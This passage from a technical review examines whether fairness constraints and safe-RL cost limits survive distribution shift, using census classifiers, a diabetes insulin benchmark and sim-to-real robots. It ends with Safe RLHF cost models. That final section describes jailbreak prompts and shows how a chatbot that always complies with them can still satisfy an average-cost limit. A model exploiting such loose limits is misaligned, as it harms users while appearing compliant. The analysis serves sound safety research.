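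The two comparisons showed different kinds of shift. Across states, a statistical test gave shift scores of 0.255 for race and about 0.036 for working hours, but only 0.0001 for income, which fits covariate shift better than label shift. Over time within a state, income scored 0.1, while every feature scored below 0.01. Part of the income shift may come from the fixed $50,000 threshold, which more people pass as wages rise. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an equal opportunity constraint is more likely to hold after a few years in one place than after a move to a new one.

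Over time, the label-shift bound was larger than the actual growth in the acceptance gap but had the right order of magnitude. Across states, the covariate-shift bound on the acceptance gap was useful only for some choices of threshold. These classifiers were not trained to satisfy a fairness limit, so the experiment measures changes in the gaps rather than failures of a constraint.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained income classifiers on 80,000 people from California, grouped by whether they were white, with a fairness tolerance of 0.01. They then tested the classifiers on 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. Over five runs, training with a demographic parity constraint gave a mean gap of 0.079 in those states, nearly eight times the tolerance, compared with 0.122 without the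 constraint. For equal opportunity, the constraint lowered the mean gap from 0.081 to 0.036, still well above the tolerance. Correcting the decisions after training gave mean gaps of 0.040 for demographic parity and 0.057 for equal opportunity.

With 80,000 training cases, sampling error should explain only a small part of the excess. The change in racial shares can't explain any of it, because if only the shares had changed, each model's gap would have stayed exactly as it was in California. So people within each racial group must have differed between states in ways that affected the model's decisions. Overall acceptance rates also point to such differences. If only the shares changed, a model's acceptance rate would change linearly with the white share, with a slope equal to its gap. For the models corrected after training, the slope across states was 0.217, more than five times their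 mean gap.

### Certifying fairness for new population shares

When only the shares of known subpopulations will change, a developer can test the model for the future mix before deployment. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) proposed algorithms for this called Shifty. Shifty uses the split-and-certify procedure of the Seldonian test, but its upper confidence bound applies to the gap in the deployment population. Barrainkua and colleagues describe two versions, one that requires the exact future shares and another that requires only an interval for each share. Any training method can supply the candidate model.

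For such a test in the region example, suppose the bank holds out 1,000 women from each region and 2,000 men, and measures exactly the acceptance rates given earlier. To estimate the gap for a future mix, it weights each woman by her region's future share divided by its share in the held-out data. The upper bounds below add 1.96 standard errors to the estimated gap.

| What the bank knows about the share of women in A | Largest estimated gap | Upper bound | Decision at a tolerance of 0.05 |
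|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.00 | 0.031 | Return the model |
| Between 45% and 55% | 0.01 | 0.041 | Return the model |
| Between 40% and 60% | 0.02 | 0.051 | Refuse |
| Exactly 20% | 0.06 | 0.093 | Refuse |

If the bank has an interval for the share instead of an exact value, it uses the worst share in that interval. The true share is a single value in the interval, so a bound that holds for the worst share also holds for the true one, with no extra allowance for testing many shares. With unlimited data, the model would pass for any share between 25% and 75%. Sampling error narrows that range to roughly 41% to 59%.

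If the future share falls outside the interval, the certificate doesn't apply. A bank that certified the model for 45% to 55% but then drew only 20% of its female applicants from region A would have a gap of 0.06. The certificate also fails if behaviour within a region changes. Suppose the regional shares stay the same, but incomes in region B fall and the model accepts 28% of women there instead of 40%. It then accepts 44% of women overall, and the gap is again 0.06. Shifty can't account for this change because it uses test data from before the change and assumes that each subpopulation stays the same.

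*[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, is a reproducibility study that used the original code. It summarizes the original claim as a high-confidence guarantee with no loss of performance, given enough training data. Having enough data matters a great deal at small tolerances, as a later comparison shows.

### Training against reweighted populations

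Shifty tests a candidate but doesn't say how to train one that will pass. A developer can instead build the possible shifts into the constraint. Let *W* be a set of reweightings of the training data, each representing a population the model might meet. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \text{loss}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{w\in W}\,\text{gap}_w(\theta) \le \varepsilon .$$

In practice this is a game in which one player looks for the reweighting with the largest gap and the other adjusts the model to reduce it. The same idea appeared earlier with a very small *W*, to allow for sampling error. Covering a change of population requires a much larger *W*. In the region example, the bank might let the share of women in A range from 20% to 50%. Training would then bring the acceptance rates for women in the two regions closer together, because the overall rate depends less on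 the mix when the difference is smaller.

The hard part is choosing *W*. In this family of methods, called distributionally robust optimization, a common choice is every population within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the training data. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Taturyan and colleagues calculate how high the divergence limit must be to cover changes in group shares. If the groups are the same size in the training data and the developer wants to cover shares from 30% to 70%, the limit must be at least 0.08. If one group makes up 20% of the training data and its share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the limit must be at least 1.15.

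Sets of this size include far more than changes in group shares. Suppose a model accepts half of each group in training. A population with a divergence of about 0.08 could keep the group shares equal but have different applicants within each group, so that the model accepts 70% of one group and 30% of the other. The gap would then be 0.40, while changing only the shares would leave it at zero. To keep the gap within 0.05 on every population in the set, a model would have to give nearly everyone the same decision. It is better for the developer to include only shifts that seem plausible, such as a change in the regional mix.

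If the future population lies outside *W*, the constraint is not guaranteed to hold for it. Reweighting also can't represent people who are missing from the training data. If the bank has no applications from region C, it can't use reweighting to find out how the model treats women there.

### Keeping the acceptance rate stable

Taturyan and colleagues propose a method that needs no estimate of the future group shares. Let π now be the share of group 1 in the population, and let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the model's acceptance rates in the two groups. The overall acceptance rate is

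$$\Phi(\pi) = r_0 + \pi\,(r_1-r_0) .$$

For a model that accepts 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1. The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap, so the overall rate is the same for every mix of groups exactly when the gap is zero. The method limits the average squared distance between Φ(π) and a target rate *t*, over a range of possible shares:

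$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\Phi(\pi)-t)^2\big] = (r_1-r_0)^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\pi) + \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Phi(\pi)]-t\big)^2 \;\le\; \delta .$$

In this formula, δ is a tolerance, not an error probability. The same limit therefore applies to both the gap and the distance between the average rate and the target. The target is normally the unconstrained model's rate.

To train the classifier, the method draws 30 possible values of the group share, reweights the training data to match each, and fits a logistic regression to each version. It adds two constant predictors, one that accepts everyone and one that accepts no one. To widen the range of gaps available, it also adds usually 20 regressions trained on data with some labels flipped. It then estimates each predictor's overall acceptance rate at 60 group shares. Finally, it solves a convex problem to find the mixture of predictors that meets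 the limit with the lowest weighted average loss.

The guarantee covers every group share in the chosen range at once, but it assumes that the people within each group stay the same. Under that assumption, the demographic parity gap couldn't change even with an ordinary constraint, so the method adds only control of the overall acceptance rate. That control is useful to a bank planning how much to lend, but gives no extra protection to one that worries only about the gap.

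The table compares the methods on the 11 states, again with a tolerance of 0.01. The robust variant uses the same components as the stability method but chooses the mixture by its worst case over group shares, plus a penalty on the gap. It has no matching tolerance, so the table shows its results at its fairest setting. The first three columns of figures are for models trained for demographic parity, and the last is for separate models trained for equal opportunity.

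| Method | Accuracy | Mean acceptance gap | Largest distance from target acceptance rate | Mean equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| Stability method | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Robust variant | 0.758 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 | 0.003 |

The stability method kept the acceptance rate closest to its target and had the highest accuracy. But its mean acceptance gap was five times the tolerance, because the states differed in more than their racial shares. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the real shift didn't exactly follow their assumption.

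Shifty was the only method that kept the mean gap below 0.01, but its accuracy was 11 points lower than the stability method's, and its acceptance rate was 40 points from the target in the worst state. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction would produce similar figures, and it would have a small gap in any population. On COMPAS, Shifty's accuracy was close to 0.5, and on Adult it was up to 0.3 lower than with unconstrained training.

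The small tolerance probably explains much of this. With 2,000 people in each of two groups and acceptance rates near one half, the standard error of a gap is 0.016, so even a perfectly fair model would usually fail a high-confidence test at 0.01. A model that gives almost everyone the same decision has much less variance and can pass. Shifty also had no advantage in this comparison, because the shares that changed were those of the protected groups themselves. Its certificate would be more useful for a limit on the gap between women and men when the regional mix is about to change and the sample is large enough to check the tolerance.

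Shifty also sometimes returned no model. On Adult and COMPAS, this happened in up to 5 of the 10 runs at a given tolerance, while on the census data it happened in only one run in 60. Taturyan and colleagues discarded these runs, so Shifty's averages include only the runs that produced a model.

### Measuring the gap on unlabelled cases

The bank can often check demographic parity without predicting the shift or assuming what kind it will be. Acceptance rates depend only on the model's decisions, so the bank can run the model on recent applications from the new region, without acting on the results, and compare the groups' acceptance rates. It needs to know each applicant's group but not who would repay. As before, it needs about 2,100 people in each group. Equal opportunity is harder to check because the bank may wait years to learn who repaid and may never find out for applicants it turned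 down.

If the gap is too large, the bank can adjust the decision thresholds. Asiaee and Aryan propose a way to do this with labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one. The first step is to estimate each group's new repayment rate, π. When TPR and FPR are fixed, the earlier identity gives π = (acceptance rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). If the model accepts 56% of group B, the estimated repayment rate is (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60 = 60%, as in the recession example.

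The method then updates each applicant's predicted chance of repaying by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. When the repayment rate falls from 70% to 60%, this ratio is 1.5/2.33, or 0.64, and a predicted chance of 50% drops to 39%. Finally, the method sets a threshold for each group so that all groups have the same acceptance rate on the unlabelled cases, choosing the rate with the lowest estimated error.

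On synthetic data, this lowered the acceptance gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and accuracy by about 2 points. Equalizing acceptance rates without updating the predictions did almost as well, with a gap of 0.023. This is expected because the update never changes the order of applicants within a group, so the bank accepts the same people at any given acceptance rate with or without it. The update matters only for choosing that rate and estimating how many decisions will be wrong.

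Even if the label-shift assumption is false, the acceptance gap will still be small, apart from sampling error, because the thresholds come from acceptance rates in the new population. The estimated repayment rates and error rate could then be badly wrong, however, and the bank might choose a poor overall acceptance rate. On the Adult dataset, when the new shares of high earners were 15% and 40%, the adjustment lowered the gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 0.846 to 0.821.

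As with other post-hoc corrections, the bank has to use group membership in its decisions, and those decisions may become less fair by another measure. In the synthetic experiment, equalizing acceptance rates raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. Asiaee and Aryan found that 500 unlabelled cases per group were enough to estimate repayment rates, but that is too few to verify the result, because the gap between two groups of 500 has a standard error of about 0.03. The bank should therefore check the adjusted model on a larger, separate set of new applications.

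## Testing a safe reinforcement-learning policy in environments it was not trained in

A robot's action determines the state in which it must act next, whereas the bank's decision to reject an applicant has little effect on who applies next. A small difference between the training environment and the real one can therefore take the robot further and further from the states it encountered in training. Safe reinforcement-learning algorithms have guarantees about expected cost only for the training environment.

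### What the training algorithms guarantee

Achiam, Held and colleagues point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that Lagrangian methods guarantee only that the policy meets the cost limit at convergence, not during training. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe area. Its cost stayed near the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and then rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust.

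Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that differ only slightly from the current policy and are estimated to meet the limit. The new policy must stay close to the current one because the estimates rely on states that the current policy visits.

Let γ be the discount factor, which multiplies a cost *k* steps ahead by γ to the power *k*. Let *r* be the largest average KL divergence allowed between the old and new policies. Let *A* be the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy and then returning to the old one. If ε is the limit, an exact update satisfies

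$$\text{expected cost of the new policy} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{\gamma A\sqrt{2r}}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

With γ = 0.99 and *r* = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times *A*. If each step costs between 0 and 1, total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless *A* is below about 0.07. The bound limits the excess to 1 only if *A* is below 0.0007. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact update with approximations and sample estimates. Achiam and colleagues therefore suggest creating a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to each step's cost.

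CPO worked much better in the experiments than this bound suggests. On the simpler tasks, the cost followed the limit almost exactly. But when a policy's cost is already at the limit, any increase violates the constraint. Both methods' guarantees refer to expected cost under the training environment's transition probabilities, so they don't apply if, for example, a floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

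### How much the cost can change when the dynamics change

A standard result called the simulation lemma bounds the change in a fixed policy's expected total when its environment changes. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the distribution of the next state moves by at most *t* in total variation, whatever the current state. The original lemma gives

$$\text{change in discounted cost} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma t}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

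With a shift of 1% per step and a discount of 0.99, this bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible cost is 100. A policy with zero cost in training could therefore have almost the maximum cost after deployment without violating the bound.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original version overstates the possible change. It adds a new error of *t* at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong, and eventually counts more than 100% of them. They instead track how much the two distributions of states still overlap. At least a share 1 − *t* of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

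$$\text{change in discounted cost} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-t)} .$$

They state the result for rewards, but the same algebra covers costs. The table compares the two bounds for a 1% shift.

| Discount | Largest possible cost | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

This bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose that in training, a robot stays forever in a state with zero cost. In deployment, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a pit, where every later step has a cost of 1. Its expected discounted cost rises from 0 to 49.7.

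With a discount of 0.99, guaranteeing a rise of at most 1 would require *t* to be about 0.0001. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 slip from a single state takes about 30,000 observed steps from that state without a slip, and the bound requires this for every state.

The expected cost in the pit example is so high because the robot can't get out. If each fall lasted ten steps and then returned the robot to its original state, the expected cost would be about 8.6. A developer who can show that errors are short-lived therefore has a much stronger argument than one who can show only that they are rare.

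### Eight algorithms on unseen diabetes patients

The diabetes benchmark by Kwon and colleagues tests in simulation whether constraints met in training still hold. It simulates type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one. At each step, a policy recommends an insulin dose and a meal, and a model of patient behaviour determines whether the patient follows the advice. Patients differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity, which the policy can't observe directly.

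The benchmark compares eight algorithms, including CPO and Lagrangian versions of two common training methods, PPO and TRPO. Kwon and colleagues trained nine policies for each algorithm, one for each combination of diabetes type and age group (child, adolescent or adult). They trained each policy on a single patient in one-day episodes, then tested the policies, without retraining, on nine other patients per cohort in seven-day episodes.

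The main outcome was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index also measures departures from healthy glucose, but penalizes low readings more heavily.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
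| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a risk index below 5 and a time in range above 80% as examples of safety requirements. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient but neither on the unseen patients. These seven lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range, an average of about two and a half hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, performed badly in both settings. CUP and FOCOPS, the two best algorithms on the training patient, had the largest losses, so training results would have been a poor guide to how well the algorithms transfer.

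### How much of the loss comes from new patients

The loss is too large and consistent to dismiss, but several features of the design limit how far the result applies to constrained training in general.

Each policy was trained on a single patient. If we treat the simulated cohort as the population, each training sample is one patient, and much of the loss is sampling error rather than a shift to a different population. Training on five patients and testing on the other five might give a much smaller loss. The benchmark is strong evidence against certifying a policy on one patient, but it doesn't show how quickly the loss shrinks with more training patients.

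The test episodes were also seven times as long as those in training, so small errors had more time to build up. Testing on the training patient for seven days would separate this effect from that of a new patient. The new patients may also be harder to treat. PCPO's time in range was slightly higher on the unseen patients, which is weak evidence against this, but PCPO controls glucose so badly that its results might not reflect how hard a patient is to treat. Training a separate policy on each test patient would show how much time in range was achievable.

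The outcomes were clinical measures, but the constraint limited total training cost, which included penalties for intervening too often and for exceeding daily caps. Kwon and colleagues found that total cost rises with the risk index and total reward rises with time in range, so the measures are related. But a policy could meet its cost limit on a new patient and still fall below 80% time in range, or exceed the limit by giving too many small doses while glucose stays normal. The results show a loss of clinical safety, which matters more to patients, but they don't measure whether the policies violated the trained constraint.

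### A shield that predicts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a component that checks the policy's proposed actions during use. It contains a model that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead. The model combines several basic patterns of glucose change and fits their weights to each patient's recent readings. This lets the shield adapt to a new patient without changing the policy.

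The shield follows different rules depending on current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it gives carbohydrates and blocks insulin, without using the prediction.
- From 60 to 80 mg/dL, it leaves the policy's choice alone, because predictions in this range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.
- At 80 mg/dL or above, it predicts the result of the policy's most likely doses, each combined with every available meal size. It lowers the probability of any action whose predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set below 180.

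The lower threshold of 80 mg/dL leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70 for prediction error. In general, suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than *m* during the prediction period. If the shield allows only actions with a predicted minimum of at least 70 + *m*, actual glucose stays at or above 70 during that period with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because subtracting an error of at most *m* from a prediction of at least 70 + *m* leaves at least 70.

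This theorem depends on how often the prediction model's largest error in a two-hour period exceeds 10 mg/dL. On simulated data, the model had a mean absolute error of 2.8 over two hours, compared with 3.2 and 4.1 for two simpler models, but a small average error doesn't show how often such large errors occur. The actual shield also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it only makes risky actions less likely and runs no prediction between 60 and 80 mg/dL.

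The probability applies to one prediction period. A week contains 84 separate two-hour periods, so if α were 1% and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a week would be 57%.

The next table shows how the shield changed time in range and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive change in the coefficient means glucose became less stable.

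| Algorithm | Type 1: time in range | Type 1: variation | Type 2, pump: time in range | Type 2, pump: variation | Type 2, no pump: time in range | Type 2, no pump: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | −2.6 | +13.5 | −6.7 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | −0.7 | +4.2 | +0.5 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | −4.3 | +3.5 | −0.4 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | −1.2 | +8.0 | +0.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
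| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | −3.2 | +14.2 | −5.5 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | −3.9 | +12.7 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | −0.4 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | −3.6 | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

Time in range improved in 22 of the 24 combinations. Kwon and colleagues highlight gains of 13 to 14 points, which come from type 2 patients with a pump. For type 1 they report an average gain of 6.1 points, which is close to the average without the two algorithms that got slightly worse. The average over all eight algorithms is 4.5. The CRPO results without a pump have a standard deviation of zero, which suggests a single run.

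In patients without a pump, the shield made glucose clearly less stable for three algorithms. With RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, time in range rose by less than one point, while glucose variation rose by about five. Kwon and colleagues cite clinical evidence that unstable glucose contributes to complications regardless of time in range, so these patients may be worse off with the shield.

A simpler shield with fixed rules and no predictions often performed worse than no shield, because its large insulin corrections pushed glucose too low, which led to extra meals and further swings. But it sometimes performed better than the predictive shield when the underlying policy was very poor. The predictive shield mostly reorders the policy's own proposals, so it can't do much if none of them is good.

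The shield would probably also improve time in range on the training patient, since its thresholds target that measure directly. These gains therefore don't directly show how much of the loss on new patients it recovers.

### Adding a danger zone during training

Some constraints change because people decide that something new is dangerous. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, tested a small example. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid described in text, such as "You are in room (1, 2)", and must avoid a danger cell. After 100 training epochs, a second cell also becomes dangerous. (The paper's text and figure disagree about where the two cells are.)

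The agent learns which moves are dangerous from examples of safe and unsafe routes. Chua and colleagues compared it with one agent with no constraint and another with a hand-written list of dangerous moves. They implemented each version both as a simple table of values and as a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. A safe success means reaching the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger cell. The violation figures can exceed 1 because an agent can enter danger cells several times in an episode.

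| Agent | Safe success before | Safe success after | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, learned constraint | 21% | 23% | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Table, no constraint | 16% | 19% | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| Table, hand-written constraint | 21% | 21% | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 30% | 29% | 1.34 | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT, hand-written constraint | 90% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

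The table-based agent with a learned constraint had fewer violations than the unconstrained one, but its violations nearly doubled after the environment changed. With only ten trials, its advantage over the agent with a hand-written constraint could be due to chance.

The DistilBERT agent had zero violations, but its safe success rate had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 over ten trials, which is only possible if it always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight. Having no violations is weak evidence that an agent is useful, because an agent that walks back and forth near the start also has none. The hand-written constraint produced a much more useful agent, with a few violations and a 90% safe success rate.

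Training continued after the change, with new examples that included the second danger cell, so the experiment measures retraining rather than generalization. A fixed policy could have passed this test only by luck, because the text given to the agent never includes which rooms are dangerous. Before testing a policy on a new hazard, the developer should check that its inputs contain some sign of the hazard. If they don't, only retraining or an outside component can help.

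The objective also used a fixed penalty weight of 0.5 with no limit, so the number of remaining violations depended on that choice.

### New layouts and recorded data

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests policies under both mild and severe changes from training. In one group of tasks, simulated robots must respect speed limits, and the test values are held out from the same range as the training values. In the other, agents train with obstacles and goals placed near the centre and are then tested on tasks outside that distribution. The paper treats the speed tasks as easier to generalize to. Success on values between those used in training does not show whether a policy will meet its constraints when obstacles are arranged differently.

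These agents adapt using a record of their recent experience, without changing their parameters. The paper reports that training with varied cost targets lets them follow different cost budgets on the unfamiliar tasks. Such an agent may incur most of its cost before it adapts, so a test should report results from its first episode separately.

Sometimes a developer has only recorded data, such as past treatment decisions, and can't try the new policy. The developer can then fit a model of the environment to the records and estimate the policy's cost in that model. Lobel and Parr note that the simulation lemma is often a key step in bounding the error of such estimates. Here *t* is the error of the fitted model, so with an error of 1% per step and a discount of 0.99, the estimate could miss a discounted cost of nearly 50. The model's error is likely to be largest in situations the old policy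 rarely reached, and a new policy may score well in the model by going there. Limiting how far the new policy departs from the old one, as conformal policy control does, keeps the estimate closer to the recorded data.

### From simulator to robot

Robots usually learn in simulation, and the standard way to prepare them for the real world is domain randomization. The developer varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training, and limits the average cost over all the variations. A policy can meet this limit and still be unsafe in some of them. Suppose the expected cost is 15 in 90% of the simulated worlds and 65 in the other 10%. The average is 20, which is within a limit of 25, but if the real robot resembles those in the 10%, its expected cost is 65.

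*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether policies trained in simulation stay within their cost limits on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Policies trained with domain randomization met the limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both machines. The paper's own method, also called SPiDR, met them on both.

SPiDR rests on a bound that is more specific than the simulation lemma:

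$$\text{real cost} \;\le\; \text{average simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\times \text{average mismatch} .$$

The mismatch measures how far the simulated next state is from the real one, and *L* is how quickly future cost can change between nearby states. The average covers the states that the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can reduce the bound by avoiding states that the simulator models badly.

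The developer can't measure the mismatch without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore gives the same state and action to several simulators with different physical properties, and measures how much their predictions of the next state differ. It multiplies this difference by a weight and adds it to the cost of the step, and training then proceeds as usual. In tests on three simulated robots, using eight or more simulators kept the cost within its limit and added little computing time.

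As and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is safe on the real robot if the added penalty is at least as large as the mismatch term. This condition can fail when the simulators share the same error, because they will then agree with one another and the penalty will be too small. There is some evidence that SPiDR can handle such errors. In a simulated version of the car task, the training simulator left out effects present in the test environment, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. The result still depends on choosing a suitable weight.

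The extra caution did not reduce performance much. On the race car, SPiDR also did better at the task, because driving more slowly kept the car from overshooting the target. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost about the same amount of reward in the move from simulation to the real robot. With RAMU, an earlier method for robust training, at its default settings, the robot followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial.

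The real-world tests included only five trials for the car and ten for the Go1. If a policy completes ten trials without a fall, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The experiments clearly show that domain randomization can fail, but they include too few trials to establish that SPiDR rarely fails.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue that randomizing simulator parameters over wide ranges produces robust but inefficient policies that stay fixed after deployment. They propose letting the robot keep learning instead, under safety constraints. This could correct errors that did not appear in any simulator, but a test result would apply only to the version of the policy that the developer tested.

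### A test protocol

The developer should first decide what counts as a new environment, such as a patient, a building or a robot, and count those rather than episodes. A thousand episodes with one patient are weak evidence of how the policy will behave with another. If a policy stays within its limit on nine randomly chosen patients, it could still fail on as many as 28% of patients, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to below 10% requires 29 patients without a failure.

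The test should use the complete system that will go into use, with its shield and with no further training. Four runs help to explain any increase in cost:

| Run | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Training environments, with episodes as long as in deployment | Whether longer episodes alone raise the cost |
| Unseen environments from the same source | Whether training used enough environments |
| Environments outside the training range | How the policy responds to a real shift |
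| A policy trained on each test environment | How much of the cost comes from a harder environment |

The last run may be impossible on real robots or patients, but it is cheap in a simulator.

For each environment, the developer should report how much the policy violates the constraint it was trained under, with an upper confidence bound, and the outcome people care about, such as time in the target glucose range. The developer should also report the share of episodes above the limit and the average of the constrained quantity over the worst tenth of episodes. A table of results by environment shows whether one patient has frequent low glucose despite an acceptable average.

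The developer should also report task success for the same episodes, including how often the policy was both safe and successful, because this can't be calculated from separate averages. If a policy stays within its cost limit in 80% of episodes and completes the task in 80%, it could do both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of them. A policy that does nothing is a useful comparison because it often has a very low cost.

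In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, an algorithm wins a task only if it has the highest reward among those with a mean cost below 25. This rule prevents an algorithm from winning by being reckless or by doing nothing. The paper also reports how often each algorithm was safe. Tomilin and colleagues found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five training runs and slowly after that, and chose ten runs with 128 test episodes each. Repeated runs are the right way to compare algorithms, but a developer about to deploy one particular policy needs the results for that policy, because an algorithm that is safe on average can still produce an unsafe policy.

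## Checking a learned cost model before relying on its limit

A simulator can count how often a robot leaves its safe area. A chatbot's limit applies instead to a score from a learned cost model, so every error in that score becomes part of the mismeasurement term.

### How Safe RLHF builds and uses a cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. Annotators labelled an answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and harmful otherwise. They also ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, compared with 62% when they gave a single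 overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harm rankings and the labels train the cost model, which gives each answer a score *C*. For a pair in which answer *a* is more harmful than answer *b*, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(C_a-C_b)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_aC_a)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_bC_b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *s* is 1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The label terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary. If the model is well calibrated, σ(*C*) is roughly the probability that an annotator would call the answer harmful. That is 2% for a score of −4 and almost 100% for a score of 8.

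Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score zero or less. That rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead and added an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter. They updated the Lagrange multiplier from a moving average of recent scores. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, updates the multiplier's logarithm, which keeps the multiplier positive.

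They repeated the process three times, training new reward and cost models in each round. From the second round on, they also attacked the current chatbot and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses to the training set. On separate evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.45%. This is strong evidence that the method reduces harm, because people made the judgments. But the evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so some of it resembled the training prompts.

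### Harm that an average limit permits

Suppose a chatbot's answers to ordinary prompts score −4. It always complies with jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and those answers score 8. The limit on the average score is zero.

| Share of jailbreak prompts | Average score | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.4 | Yes |
| 20% | −1.6 | Yes |
| 33% | 0.0 | Just |
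| 40% | 0.8 | No |

The chatbot behaves identically in every row. The developer could lower the limit to −3.4, which appears to restrict harmful answers to 5%. But if further training lowers the scores of ordinary answers from −4 to −6, perhaps by adding unnecessary warnings, the same limit allows almost 19% of answers to be seriously harmful.

The mix of training prompts therefore affects how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues changed the mix in every round, and adding harmless prompts would have loosened the limit without changing its stated value. A separate limit for each type of prompt is safer, because if the average cost is within the limit for every type, it is within the limit for any mix of those types. (This isn't true of the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, as with the bank's regional limits.) Limits by type still don't cover new types of prompt, or jailbreaks that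 become more effective.

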